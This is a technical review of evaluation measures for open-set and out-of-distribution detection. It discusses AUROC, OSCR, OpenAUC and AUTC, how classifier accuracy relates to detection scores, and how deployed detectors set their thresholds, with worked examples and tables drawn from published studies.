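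Images from separate classes can still look alike. With CIFAR-100 as the known dataset, outlier exposure has an AUROC of 88.3 percent on near unknowns, compared with 80.3 percent for MSP. Zhang and colleagues attribute its success to the similarity between the 597 outlier classes used in training and TinyImageNet, one of the two near test sets. On far unknowns, its AUROC is 81.4 percent, below the 85.7 percent for GODIN, which uses no outliers.

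Contamination can also undermine the rule. In the ImageNet-200 test, the known classes are 200 of the 1,000 in ImageNet-1K, and the other 800 serve as training outliers. In SSB-hard, one of the test sets, 41.6 percent of the images contain an object from the 1,000 classes. Many of those objects probably belong to the 800 outlier classes, so a network trained on those classes may already have learned to reject them.

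Training on similar outliers is reasonable when people know what the unknown inputs will look like. For example, a factory that expects stones among its grain should train on pictures of stones. The test then needs to measure performance on stones and on unexpected objects separately, as Palechor and colleagues did by keeping their negative classes apart from the unknown ones. For the unexpected objects, a tester can divide the classes outside the known set into three groups, for outlier training, tuning and testing, and rotate them so that each class appears in the test once. Repeating the training with outliers from a different source would show how much of any improvement depends on how closely the outliers resemble the test images.

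## How classifier accuracy affects detection scores

A detector's AUROC depends on both the underlying classifier and how the detector turns the classifier's outputs into a score. Vaze and colleagues found that classifiers that label known images more accurately also tend to separate them better from unknown ones. A new method can therefore seem to beat an old one only because its inventors trained their classifier for longer. AUROC also doesn't measure whether the classifier correctly labels the images that the detector accepts.

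### The correlation between accuracy and AUROC

Vaze and colleagues found a correlation of 0.95 between accuracy on the known classes and AUROC. They trained a small convolutional network in three ways: ordinary training, with MSP as the detection score; ARPL, the method that ARPL+ improves on; and ARPL+CS, which adds artificial "confusing samples" that stand in for unknown classes. They ran each method on the standard image tasks, with five class splits per task. Very accurate classifiers might have been expected to be poor detectors, because a network that has fitted six classes closely could force everything else into them.

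This correlation is calculated across different datasets, which probably inflates it. Handwritten digits are easy to classify and easy to tell from unknown digits, while TinyImageNet is hard in both respects. Accuracy and detection scores would therefore rise together across these datasets even if improving a classifier never improved detection.

In a second experiment that avoids this problem, Vaze and colleagues used only the TinyImageNet splits and improved one network's training step by step. The table shows most of the steps, with MLS as the detection score and all results in percent.

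| Training | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 100 passes through the data | 64.3 | 69.6 |
| 200 passes, better learning-rate schedule | 77.7 | 74.8 |
| The same, with stronger random changes to the images | 79.8 | 76.6 |
| 600 passes, with a gradual start | 82.5 | 78.4 |
| The same, with label smoothing | 84.2 | 83.0 |
| Five such networks combined | 85.3 | 84.0 |

Across all the training settings, the correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.93. The classes and the network design stayed the same, so this is good evidence that better training improves detection, but weaker evidence that higher accuracy is the cause. The first improvement raised accuracy by 13.4 points and AUROC by 5.2. Label smoothing, which trains the network towards less extreme probabilities, raised accuracy by only 1.7 points but AUROC by 4.6, so it must have helped the detector in some way that accuracy doesn't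 measure.

The effect on AUROC also depends on why accuracy differs. In the table, AUROC rises by about 0.6 points for each point of accuracy. Accuracy has a standard deviation of 4.8 points across random TinyImageNet splits, so if easier classes had the same effect as better training, AUROC would have a standard deviation of about 3 points. Its actual standard deviation was 1.4 points.

On ImageNet, Vaze and colleagues compared ready-made networks of several designs. The correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.88 for the hard unknown classes and 0.63 for the easy ones. A vision transformer pretrained on some of the unknown classes was an exception. Among ResNets alone, the correlation was 0.99 for the hard classes and 1.00 for the easy ones. Accuracy therefore seems to predict AUROC better among similar networks than among different ones. Vaze and colleagues also note that the trend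 on the small tasks looks less clear at very high accuracies. This may be because AUROC is then also close to its maximum, or because the relation really weakens.

### How better training changes a ranking

The MSP baseline results used in later papers came from Neal and colleagues, whose code trained networks for only 30 epochs. Vaze and colleagues trained theirs for 600 and applied similar improvements to two competing methods. The table shows AUROC, in percent, before and after these changes.

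| Method | CIFAR-10, published | CIFAR-10, better training | TinyImageNet, published | TinyImageNet, better training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 67.7 | 90.1 | 57.7 | 82.7 |
| Synthetic images (Neal and colleagues) | 69.9 | 87.2 | 58.6 | 62.6 |
| ARPL+CS | 91.0 | 93.9 | 78.2 | 82.5 |
| MLS | – | 93.6 | – | 83.0 |

In the published CIFAR-10 results, training on synthetic images beat MSP by 2.2 points. When Vaze and colleagues trained the classifiers for both methods better, it scored 2.9 points below MSP. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because they didn't improve the training of the network that generates the images. But it shows that a small lead over a badly trained baseline is very weak evidence that a method is better.

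Differences in training can also account for leads over the best earlier methods. With better training, MLS had an average AUROC 1.6 points above the published average for ARPL+CS on the six standard tasks. When ARPL+CS was also trained better, the difference was 0.03 points. Comparing the new MLS figures with the old ARPL+CS figures would therefore have repeated the original mistake, this time in favor of MLS.

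### Why accuracy might help

Vaze and colleagues explain the correlation through calibration. A classifier is perfectly calibrated if its confidence equals its chance of being right, so that it labels 70 percent of images correctly among those to which it assigns a probability of 0.7. Their argument has three steps:

1. With unlimited training data, minimising the usual training loss gives a perfectly calibrated classifier.
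2. A classifier with a lower test error is probably closer to that ideal, so it should be better calibrated.
3. If images of new classes receive low confidence, a classifier whose confidence is more trustworthy should be better at detecting them.

The third step is the weakest because calibration only describes images of the known classes, for which one of the classifier's labels is correct. A classifier could be perfectly calibrated on cats and dogs and still label every raccoon as one or the other with a probability of 0.99.

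A calibrated classifier can still fail to rank known images above unknown ones. A classifier that is right 80 percent of the time and assigns every image a confidence of 0.8 is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5 because every known image ties with every unknown one.

Their best results on TinyImageNet also fit the argument badly. They set the strength of label smoothing to 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, so under the usual formula the target probability for the correct one of 20 classes is 1 − 0.9 + 0.9/20 = 0.145. A network that met this target would be right about 84 percent of the time but only about 15 percent confident, which is very poor calibration. MSP still reached an AUROC of 82.7 percent with this training.

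A second explanation, based on the strength of the network's internal features, has more direct support. For an image of class c with logits z₁ to z_K, the training loss is

loss = −z_c + log(exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)).

Each logit is the product of the image's features and a set of weights for that class. If the network already labels an image correctly, strengthening its features increases the gap between the correct class's logit, z_c, and the others, which lowers the loss. If the network is unsure or wrong, strong features can make the loss much larger, so training tends to weaken them. Longer training should therefore strengthen the features of familiar images and leave features weak for images the network is unsure about.

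Vaze and colleagues found that, on a CIFAR-10 split, images from known and unknown classes had features of similar magnitude at the start of training, but the features of known images grew much more as training went on. Feature magnitude alone was a good detection score. This explains why longer training helps MLS in particular, although it doesn't imply that every way of raising accuracy will help.

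### Where the relation fails

Wang and colleagues later reported that detection improved as classifier accuracy rose on small datasets but got worse on large ones. Their main text gives the large-scale finding in one sentence, without a correlation coefficient, so it is hard to judge how strong the effect was. Their findings and those of Vaze and colleagues could both be correct, because the two studies varied different things. Vaze and colleagues mostly compared network designs with ordinary training, whereas Wang and colleagues compared training methods and averaged over several detection scores.

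Wang and colleagues' small cross-dataset tests also include clear exceptions. The table lists the average AUROC (in percent) of MLS on six other datasets for four ways of training a classifier on all ten CIFAR-10 classes.

| Training | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Mixup | 95.8 | 86.6 |
| Ordinary | 95.5 | 94.4 |
| Outlier exposure | 94.2 | 98.6 |
| ARPL+CS | 91.0 | 95.1 |

The most accurate classifier has the lowest AUROC. Training on mixup's blended images probably makes strong features less specific to familiar images. On class splits, mixup slightly improved both accuracy and the AUROC of MLS, so the mismatch between accuracy and AUROC may be limited to unknown images from other datasets.

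Accurate classifiers can also fail badly on particular images while their average performance improves. In *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns*, Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026) study unknown images so similar to a known class that the classifier accepts them with high confidence. They found that stronger networks can make this problem worse. AUROC could still rise, because a network could separate most unknown images more clearly while assigning higher confidence to the few that closely resemble a known bird or aircraft.

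### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Two detection scores are easy to compare fairly if both work on a trained classifier. The tester computes both from the same network's outputs, so the classifier's accuracy is the same for both.

Methods that change the training are harder to compare. They should at least share the same class splits, network architecture, pretraining data and data augmentation. Each method, including the baseline, should also be tuned with the same effort. Vaze and colleagues chose their settings on 20 percent of the training images from the known classes, which gave the detector no information about the unknown classes.

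Training every method with identical settings can still be unfair. When Vaze and colleagues retrained OpenHybrid, a method that also models how common features are, it did much worse than its published results. They attribute this to its original training, which used 10,000 passes through the data and much larger batches of images. A limit of 600 passes may be enough for MSP but too short for a method that learns more slowly. One solution is to train each method for several different lengths of time and compare AUROCs at similar accuracy.

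Every paper should report closed-set accuracy next to AUROC, but Vaze and colleagues found that papers often omitted it. A difference in accuracy between two methods may explain a difference in their AUROCs, but if their accuracies are nearly the same, something else must explain it. On the bird species, for example, MLS and ARPL+ had accuracies of 86.2 and 85.9 percent, but their AUROCs on the easy unknown species differed by 4.8 points.

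### Scoring the label as well as the decision

If a classifier's "cat" and "dog" labels are swapped, the system labels most cats as dogs, but AUROC doesn't change because the detection scores stay the same. Palechor and colleagues therefore consider AUROC unsuitable for open-set recognition, where the labels matter too.

They use the open-set classification rate (OSCR) instead, a curve adapted from face recognition. For each threshold t, it plots two rates:

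correct classification rate = known images with the right label and a score of at least t, divided by all known images;

false-positive rate = unknown images with a score of at least t, divided by all unknown images.

The curve resembles a ROC curve, except that an image from a known class raises it only if the classifier labels the image correctly. When the threshold is so low that the detector accepts every image, the curve's height equals the closed-set accuracy.

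Wang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *OpenAUC*, turn this curve into a single number with a simple meaning. For a known and an unknown image drawn at random,

OpenAUC = P(the known image has the right label and scores above the unknown one).

This equals the area under the OSCR curve if both use the same detection score. It cannot exceed either the accuracy or the AUROC.

The nine-image example from the ROC curve shows how the measures differ. The known images scored 0.98, 0.95, 0.90, 0.70 and 0.55, and the unknown ones scored 0.90, 0.60, 0.50 and 0.40. Suppose classifiers X and Y differ only in that X mislabels the known image that scored 0.95, while Y mislabels the one that scored 0.55.

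| Threshold | False-positive rate | True-positive rate | Correct classification rate, X | Correct classification rate, Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0/4 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| 0.95 | 0/4 | 2/5 | 1/5 | 2/5 |
| 0.90 | 1/4 | 3/5 | 2/5 | 3/5 |
| 0.70 | 1/4 | 4/5 | 3/5 | 4/5 |
| 0.60 | 2/4 | 4/5 | 3/5 | 4/5 |
| 0.55 | 2/4 | 5/5 | 4/5 | 4/5 |
| 0.50 | 3/4 | 5/5 | 4/5 | 4/5 |
| 0.40 | 4/4 | 5/5 | 4/5 | 4/5 |

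Cutting the plot into four strips, as before, gives average heights of 0.3, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.8 for X and 0.5, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.8 for Y. The area is 0.625 for X and 0.725 for Y.

Counting pairs gives the same result. AUROC credits 16.5 of the 20 pairs, including half credit for the tie at 0.90. The image that X mislabels scores above all four unknown images, so OpenAUC removes four pairs and leaves 12.5. The image that Y mislabels scores above only two of them, which leaves 14.5. The formula of Wang, Xu and colleagues gives no credit for ties, so both OpenAUC values would be 0.025 lower.

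### Why accuracy and AUROC together are not enough

Systems X and Y both have an accuracy of 80 percent and an AUROC of 0.825, but Y is better. At a threshold of 0.70, each accepts four known images and one unknown image. Y labels all four known images correctly, while X labels only three correctly.

Wang, Xu and colleagues use this kind of example to argue against combining accuracy and AUROC after computing them separately. Suppose a correctly labelled known image scores above an unknown image, and a mislabelled known image scores below it. Swapping the scores of the two known images changes neither accuracy nor AUROC, but a threshold between those scores now accepts the mislabelled image instead of the correctly labelled one. Any formula that uses only accuracy and AUROC gives the same result before and after the swap.

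The open-set F-score, which combines precision and recall over the known classes at one threshold, has a similar fault. Suppose a system correctly rejects a raccoon, which belongs to an unknown class, but labels a dog "cat". If it instead labels the raccoon "cat" and rejects the dog, it still has one false "cat" and one missed dog, so the F-score is the same. With enough mislabelled known images, repeating this exchange produces a system that never rejects an unknown image but has the same F-score.

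The argument shows that accuracy and AUROC can miss a real difference, but not how often this happens in practice. Wang, Xu and colleagues provide some evidence. They trained networks to maximise OpenAUC, using blends of features from different known classes as artificial unknowns. When they dropped the requirement that the known image be classified correctly, so that training optimised accuracy and AUROC separately, OpenAUC fell from 89.2 to 87.6 percent on CIFAR-10 and from 75.9 to 74.0 percent on TinyImageNet. These differences are modest, and a method trained to maximise OpenAUC has an obvious advantage when scored on it.

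It seems best to report accuracy and AUROC alongside OpenAUC. A low OpenAUC could come from wrong class predictions or from poor detection, and a reader needs the other two figures to tell which.

OpenAUC also averages over thresholds that nobody would use, as AUROC does. Wang, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this could mislead in applications such as self-driving, where the system must catch nearly all unknown objects. They suggest a partial version that covers only low false-positive rates. They also prove that if OpenAUC is k and the threshold rejects a share a of known images, the detector rejects at least

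1 − (1 − k)/a

of the unknown ones. With an OpenAUC of 0.9, a threshold that rejects 20 percent of known images must reject at least half of the unknown images. At 95 percent recall, where a is 0.05, the formula gives a negative number and guarantees nothing unless OpenAUC is above 0.95.

### A large comparison of AUROC and OSCR

In *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques*, Bisgin, Palechor and colleagues (2024) tested whether the choice of measure changes which methods look best. They ran all 15 combinations of three network training methods and five detection methods on each of the three ImageNet splits that Palechor and colleagues had defined. They "vigorously discourage" using AUROC and report it only to show that it can lead to wrong conclusions.

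MLS with one of the three kinds of training had the best AUROC on every split, but other methods often had better correct classification rates. The table shows two examples, in percent. In P1 the known classes are dogs and the unknown classes are not animals, while in P3 the known and unknown classes come from the same mixture of categories.

| Split and training | Detection method | AUROC | Correct classification rate at 1% false positives | At 10% false positives |
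|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1, entropic loss | MLS | 97.9 | 49.6 | 67.3 |
| P1, entropic loss | OpenMax | 95.4 | 58.6 | 67.2 |
| P3, ordinary | MLS | 83.6 | 21.1 | 51.9 |
| P3, ordinary | MSP | 80.1 | – | 54.0 |

In P1, OpenMax is the better choice if only 1 percent of unknown images can be accepted, despite its lower AUROC. In P3, MLS has a higher AUROC than MSP but correctly labels and accepts fewer known images at a 10 percent false-positive rate. Bisgin and colleagues conclude that no method they tried gave a reasonable improvement over MSP when the known and unknown classes were similar.

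These results support reporting OSCR curves, but they don't separate two objections to AUROC, that it ignores whether predicted labels are correct and that it averages over all false-positive rates. The two methods in each example start from the same trained network and have similar accuracy, so the reversals may come largely from looking at low false-positive rates. Ordinary true-positive rates, measured at false-positive rates of 1 and 10 percent, might also reverse some of the rankings. Reporting them alongside OSCR would show how much the correctness of the labels matters.

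Bisgin and colleagues also object to using the area under the OSCR curve. Many softmax scores round to exactly 1, so for some methods no threshold gives a very low false-positive rate, and the curve stops before it reaches the left side of the plot. This is why MSP has no value at 1 percent in the table. OpenAUC avoids this problem by counting pairs, and it could give half credit for ties. Their other objection, that the area doesn't indicate which threshold to use, also applies to AUROC.

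The strongest defence of AUROC is that some systems only need to detect unknown inputs. A factory may want an alarm for foreign objects, or a research team may want to remove irrelevant pictures from a collection before anyone labels them. The classifier's labels for the accepted images don't matter in either case. Hendrycks and Gimpel treated detecting wrong labels and detecting unknown inputs as two related problems, and tested each separately. Bisgin and colleagues themselves say that AUROC evaluates out-of-distribution detection. Their criticism is convincing when a paper uses AUROC as its only evidence for a system that must also classify the images it accepts.

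### Correctly labelled and mislabelled images

AUROC and OpenAUC together reveal something that neither shows alone. Let a be the accuracy. Let A_c be the AUROC for correctly labelled known images against unknown ones, and A_m the AUROC for mislabelled known images against the same unknown ones. Then

AUROC = a × A_c + (1 − a) × A_m,

OpenAUC = a × A_c.

Dividing OpenAUC by the accuracy gives A_c. Subtracting OpenAUC from AUROC and dividing by 1 − a gives A_m.

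For MLS on the easy ImageNet classes, Vaze and colleagues report an accuracy of 78.8 percent, an AUROC of 78.7 and an OSCR of 67.0. The calculation gives

A_c = 0.670/0.788 = 0.85,

A_m = (0.787 − 0.670)/(1 − 0.788) = 0.55.

The detector separates correctly labelled images from unknown ones fairly well, but it can barely distinguish mislabelled images from unknown ones.

These two figures are derived here, and Vaze and colleagues do not report them. The derivation relies on the assumption that OSCR means the area under the curve, computed with the same detection score as AUROC. Bisgin and colleagues complain that the paper doesn't specify how OSCR is calculated, but they also assume it is the area. In the TinyImageNet experiments, switching from MSP to MLS without changing the network lowered OSCR from 51.4 to 50.7 percent, which suggests that OSCR did use the detection score.

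The same calculation for ARPL+ and for the hard classes gives the last two columns below, with all figures in percent.

| Method | Unknown classes | Accuracy | AUROC | OSCR | AUROC, correctly labelled | AUROC, mislabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLS | easy | 78.8 | 78.7 | 67.0 | 85.0 | 55.2 |
| ARPL+ | easy | 78.2 | 79.3 | 66.3 | 84.8 | 59.6 |
| MLS | hard | 78.8 | 72.8 | 63.4 | 80.5 | 44.3 |
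| ARPL+ | hard | 78.2 | 74.0 | 63.0 | 80.6 | 50.5 |

ARPL+ has a higher AUROC than MLS on both sets of unknown classes, but almost all of its advantage comes from images that it mislabels. The two methods are practically equal on images they label correctly, and MLS has the higher OSCR. Whether ARPL+ is the better detector therefore depends on whether users want to accept images that the classifier will mislabel.

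The decomposition also suggests why accuracy and AUROC rise together. If mislabelled images score much like unknown ones, labelling more of them correctly raises AUROC, even if the detector is no better at separating either the correctly labelled or the mislabelled images from unknown images. At the easy-class values for MLS, each extra point of accuracy would add about 0.3 points of AUROC in this way.

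On TinyImageNet, this effect seems to account for most of the AUROC gain from basic improvements in training. Accuracy rose from 64.3 to 77.7 percent, and OSCR rose from 50.7 to 64.3 percent. AUROC rose by 5.2 points, about 4.1 of which came from the larger share of correctly labelled images, according to the formulas. For label smoothing, the share accounts for only about 0.6 of the 4.6 points gained, and better separation within the two groups accounts for the rest. These estimates are rough because they use averages over five splits, but they suggest that similar increases in AUROC can have quite different causes.

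### Is rejecting a mislabelled image an error?

Suppose a classifier would mislabel a photograph of a dog as a cat, and the detector rejects the photograph. Under AUROC, the rejection counts as a mistake because "dog" is a known class. Under OSCR and OpenAUC, the image earns no credit whether the detector accepts or rejects it. A third option is to count the rejection as correct, since it prevents a wrong label.

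Several papers take the third view. Cen and colleagues (2023), in *The Devil is in the Wrongly-classified Samples*, argue that a system should reject both unknown images and images from known classes that the classifier gets wrong. Averly and Chao (2023), in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, propose detecting whatever a deployed model can't predict correctly, whether the cause is a new class or a change in appearance. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (2022) counts an image as in-distribution only if the model's prediction matches what people expect, and estimates the threshold from correctly classified training images.

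Whether misclassified known images count as positives makes a large difference in the nine-image example. In the last row below, only correctly classified known images count as positives, and misclassified ones count as negatives along with the unknown images.

| Measure | Classifier X | Classifier Y |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.825 | 0.825 |
| OpenAUC | 0.625 | 0.725 |
| AUROC with mislabelled images as negatives | 0.675 | 0.925 |

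Y does very well on the last measure because its one mislabelled image has the lowest score of any known image, whereas X assigns high confidence to its mislabelled image.

The unified measure also has a weakness, because which images count as positive depends on the classifier. A classifier that labels only one known image in ten correctly could get a perfect 1 if those images have the highest scores, while its OpenAUC couldn't exceed 0.10. A paper that uses the unified measure therefore has to report accuracy too. The result also depends on the mix of unknown and mislabelled images in the test, because one group may be harder to reject than the other.

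*OpenMix* (Zhu et al., 2023) says that known images the classifier mislabels are typically harder to detect than images from a different distribution, because networks are more confident about them. The derived figures for MLS on ImageNet support this only in part. A mislabelled known image outscores an easy unknown one 55 percent of the time, but a hard unknown one only 44 percent. The claim may hold for very different images but not for closely related classes. Known objects in the background of some "unknown" images may also have raised those images' scores.

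One detection score may not be enough to catch both mislabelled and unknown images. *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (2023) proves that the best strategy has to balance the two tasks, and its proposed detector combines two scores. MSP and MLS show this conflict on TinyImageNet with the simplest training. The same derivation gives MLS an AUROC of 53 percent for mislabelled images against unknown ones, and MSP 49 percent. For correctly labelled images against unknown ones, MSP is slightly ahead, at 80 percent to 79. MLS therefore had the higher overall AUROC only because it gave higher scores to mislabelled images.

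How a rejection is counted should depend on what happens after it. If a person checks every rejected image, rejecting a dog that the classifier would have called a cat is useful, and the unified measure fits. If a rejection means "this is a new class", the same decision is a false alarm. For example, a plankton survey would waste a biologist's time if it reported a new organism whenever its classifier would have mislabeled a familiar one. *Mixed-Prior Decision Risk for Open-Set Recognition* (2026) separates three errors: accepting an image from an unknown class, accepting an image from a known class but giving it the wrong label, and rejecting an image from a known class. Reporting the three error rates at a stated threshold lets readers decide how much each error matters for their own use.

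## From a benchmark score to a threshold in use

AUROC needs no threshold, and FPR95 takes its threshold from the test scores. Someone who deploys a detector has to choose a threshold before any unknown input arrives. A good benchmark score is useful only if that threshold works nearly as well as the best one in the test.

### Setting a threshold from known data

Known data are enough to limit how many known inputs the detector rejects. Suppose a grain-sorting factory can tolerate rejecting 5 percent of its good grain. It could proceed as follows:

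1. Set aside 1,000 images of good grain that played no part in training or tuning the classifier.
2. Compute their detection scores and sort them from lowest to highest.
3. Use the 50th lowest score as the threshold, and reject any input that scores below it.

If a future image of good grain comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 places in the combined ranking. The chance that the score falls below the threshold is therefore 50/1,001, or just under 5 percent, however the scores are distributed. This method is a form of conformal prediction, which uses scores to guarantee limits on error rates. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) presents it as a general way to limit false alarms in outlier detection.

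The 5 percent is an average over all the sets of 1,000 images the factory might have collected, so any one set may give a higher or lower rate. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)* (Novello, Dalmau and Andeol, 2024) applies an earlier statistical result to this problem. If the threshold is the kth lowest of n scores, the true rejection rate follows a Beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k. The table shows what this implies for a 5 percent target.

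| Known images set aside | True rejection rate, 95% range |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.6 to 9.9% |
| 1,000 | 3.7 to 6.4% |
| 10,000 | 4.6 to 5.4% |

Novello and colleagues checked the result on more than 530,000 spare images of house numbers. They set a threshold on each of 53 separate groups of 10,000 images, measured the rejection rate on all the others, and found a spread very close to the prediction. A factory can allow for this spread by choosing a lower threshold. With 1,000 images, using the 39th lowest score instead of the 50th gives about 95 percent confidence that the true rejection rate is at most 5 percent.

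A threshold set to accept 95 percent of known inputs can still accept most unknown inputs. If the detector's scores were random, it would accept 95 percent of those too. The 95 percent is also only an average over the known classes, and *GHOST* (2025) reports that accuracy varies greatly between them as a system rejects more unknown inputs.

### Stand-ins for the unknown

Under the unknown-positive convention, setting a threshold that catches 95 percent of unknown inputs requires scores for unknown inputs. *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching* (2026) points out that a representative sample is hard to assemble because the unknowns in deployment are what the system did not see in training. People therefore use stand-ins, and the result depends on how well these match the unknowns in deployment.

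Humblot-Renaux and colleagues applied ODIN to a CIFAR-10 classifier, using CIFAR-100 images as stand-ins for out-of-distribution inputs. They chose the threshold at which the two error rates were equal, 19.6 percent each. At that threshold, ODIN accepted 0.5 percent of TinyImageNet images but 17.0 percent of house-number images.

Some of the known classes can stand in for unknown ones. *Open-Set Vein Biometric Recognition with Deep Metric Learning* (2026) leaves some known people out of a vein-recognition system's list of enrolled users and treats them as strangers when choosing the threshold. Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, use the same idea to choose detectors' internal settings. They leave out some of the known classes, train a network on the rest, and look for settings that separate the two groups. They repeat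 this with different classes left out, then apply the settings that worked best on average to the network trained on all the classes.

Mondal and colleagues compared this method with tuning on the separate images that the OpenOOD benchmark provides, and the results were mixed. For CIFAR-10 and near unknowns, ReAct, a detector with one setting, had an AUROC of 87.5 percent with their method and 87.1 percent with OpenOOD's images. PLF, which has seven settings, had 86.8 percent with their method and 89.7 percent with OpenOOD's images. A threshold may be harder to transfer than these settings, because a network trained on fewer classes can produce generally higher or lower scores.

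Cruz, Rabinowitz and colleagues, in *Operational Open-Set Recognition and PostMax Refinement*, made the choice of threshold part of the test. Their measure, Operational Open-Set Accuracy, sets the threshold on a validation set of known images and stand-in unknowns, then applies it unchanged to the test images. Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025), in *COSTARR*, used this measure to compare detectors on five ImageNet classifiers and four sets of unknown images. MSP beat SCALE and NNGuide, which were included for their strong results on OpenOOD, in 39 of 40 comparisons.

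Poorly chosen thresholds don't seem to be the main reason, because MSP also had a larger area under the OSCR curve in all 40 comparisons, and that area doesn't depend on a single threshold. SCALE and NNGuide may work poorly with some of these networks, and both measures also depend on whether the accepted images are classified correctly.

*SmoothOperator* (2026) rejects Operational Open-Set Accuracy because stand-ins from another dataset may poorly represent the real boundary between known and unknown classes. This objection is reasonable for closely related classes, such as bird species. The paper instead reports the correct classification rate at the threshold that accepts 5 percent of unknown images, but finding that threshold requires those unknown images, which a deployed system does not have.

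### When known inputs change

Both kinds of threshold become unreliable when known inputs start to look different. A new camera or a dirty lens can lower the scores of familiar objects, and the images set aside earlier no longer represent them. The table shows the effect when known and unknown scores are Gaussian, their means start two standard deviations apart, and only the known scores fall.

| Fall in known scores, in standard deviations | Known inputs rejected, threshold set to accept 95% of known inputs | Known inputs rejected, threshold set to catch 95% of unknown inputs |
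|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 36% |
| 0.5 | 13% | 56% |
| 1 | 26% | 74% |

If the scores of unknown inputs also change, the detector will catch a different share of them, no matter how the operator set the threshold.

Counting alarms isn't enough to identify why they have increased. Suppose 1 percent of inputs are unknown and the detector accepts 95 percent of known inputs and rejects 5.6 percent of all inputs. If the rejection rate rises to 13 percent, the scores of known inputs may have fallen by half a standard deviation, or the share of unknown inputs may have risen to about 14 percent. Someone has to look at some recent inputs to find out which happened. If the known inputs have changed, operators can use a new sample of them to set a new threshold. The face-matching paper likewise warns that operators must work out the threshold again for each deployment, because it depends on the matching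 software, the conditions and the people involved.

### High AUROC with a bad threshold

Khosla and Gangadharaiah (2022) showed in *Evaluating the Practical Utility of Confidence-score based Techniques* that a detector with a better AUROC can do much worse once someone has to choose a threshold. They trained classifiers on seven sets of chatbot messages and compared several detection scores. Two of these, cosine similarity (which compares directions) and the Mahalanobis distance, measure how similar a message is to known ones in the network's internal representation.

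They first followed common practice and used one validation set both to tune the classifier and to choose the threshold. They chose the threshold that gave the highest sum of accuracy on known messages and recall on unknown ones. They then repeated the experiment, reserving a third of the known validation messages for choosing the threshold. The table shows results on three of the datasets, averaged over ten runs. Accuracy in the table covers all test messages, with "unknown" as one more class.

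| Dataset | Detection score | AUROC (%) | Accuracy, shared validation data (%) | Accuracy, separate data for the threshold (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 | MSP | 96.5 | 90.1 | 90.9 |
| CLINC150 | Cosine | 97.4 | 52.3 | 91.8 |
| CLINC150 | Mahalanobis | 97.6 | 83.7 | 92.1 |
| Banking77, 75% of intents known | MSP | 86.7 | 82.2 | 81.6 |
| Banking77, 75% of intents known | Cosine | 89.9 | 36.3 | 83.6 |
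| Banking77, 75% of intents known | Mahalanobis | 90.6 | 44.3 | 83.7 |
| StackOverflow, 75% of intents known | MSP | 90.0 | 83.1 | 83.4 |
| StackOverflow, 75% of intents known | Cosine | 91.9 | 39.9 | 84.9 |
| StackOverflow, 75% of intents known | Mahalanobis | 91.9 | 71.8 | 84.9 |

With shared validation data, cosine similarity had a higher AUROC than MSP on all three datasets but was far less accurate. With separate data, it was slightly more accurate than MSP on all three. The AUROC ranking was therefore a fair guide to the detectors' accuracy with a good threshold, but the thresholds chosen on shared validation data were bad.

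Khosla and Gangadharaiah suggest that the classifier had slightly overfitted the known validation messages. Those messages scored as more familiar than new messages from the same intents, so the threshold was too strict. The cosine score probably had a further problem, because it is a message's highest similarity to any validation message, and a known validation message would match itself perfectly. This would explain why its validation AUROC was 100.0 percent on every dataset.

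The remedy only requires setting aside some known messages for choosing the threshold. But both versions of the experiment also used unknown messages to choose it (100 for CLINC150). For Banking77 and StackOverflow, these presumably came from the same withheld intents as the test messages. Thresholds chosen without such examples might give worse results than those in the last column.

### Equal AUROC with different separation

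Humblot-Renaux and colleagues argue that AUROC hides how sensitive a detector is to the choice of threshold. They describe two imaginary detectors, each with an AUROC of 100 percent. The first scores almost all known inputs near one end of the scale and unknown inputs near the other, so nearly any threshold works. The second leaves almost no gap between the two groups' scores, so a slightly misplaced threshold causes many errors.

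Their proposed measure, the Area Under the Threshold Curve (AUTC), requires scores between 0 and 1. For each threshold t, take the share of known inputs that the detector rejects and the share of unknown inputs that it accepts. Plot both shares against t, find the area under each curve, and average the two areas:

AUTC = ½ (area under the known-rejected curve + area under the unknown-accepted curve).

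A perfect detector with complete separation has an AUTC of 0, and a random one has an AUTC of 0.5. The first imaginary detector has an AUTC of 0.052, and the second has an AUTC of 0.427.

The formula has a simpler form. The area under the known-rejected curve equals 1 minus the average known score, and the area under the unknown-accepted curve equals the average unknown score. Therefore

AUTC = ½ (1 − average known score + average unknown score).

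In the nine-image example from the ROC curve, the known scores average 0.816 and the unknown scores average 0.600, so AUTC is (1 − 0.816 + 0.600)/2 = 0.392.

Rescaling the scores changes AUTC even when it changes no decision. Squaring all nine scores lowers the averages to 0.693 and 0.395, which improves AUTC to 0.351. A more extreme order-preserving rescaling could push all the second imaginary detector's known scores close to 1 and its unknown scores close to 0, giving it a nearly perfect AUTC. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues acknowledge that their measure is sensitive to such transformations.

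Their own experiment also shows AUTC ranking two detectors in the wrong order. They compared ODIN with SNGP, a network designed to preserve distances between inputs, using CIFAR-10 as the known classes. The last column below gives the share of unknown images accepted when each detector accepts 95 percent of known ones. All figures are in percent.

| Unknown images | Detector | AUROC | AUTC (lower is better) | Unknown images accepted |
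|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet | ODIN | 99.1 | 33.6 | 4.3 |
| TinyImageNet | SNGP | 97.4 | 26.4 | 14.1 |
| LSUN scenes | ODIN | 97.9 | 35.2 | 11.4 |
| LSUN scenes | SNGP | 99.1 | 16.1 | 5.0 |
| House numbers | ODIN | 89.9 | 40.4 | 50.9 |
| House numbers | SNGP | 99.1 | 18.3 | 5.0 |

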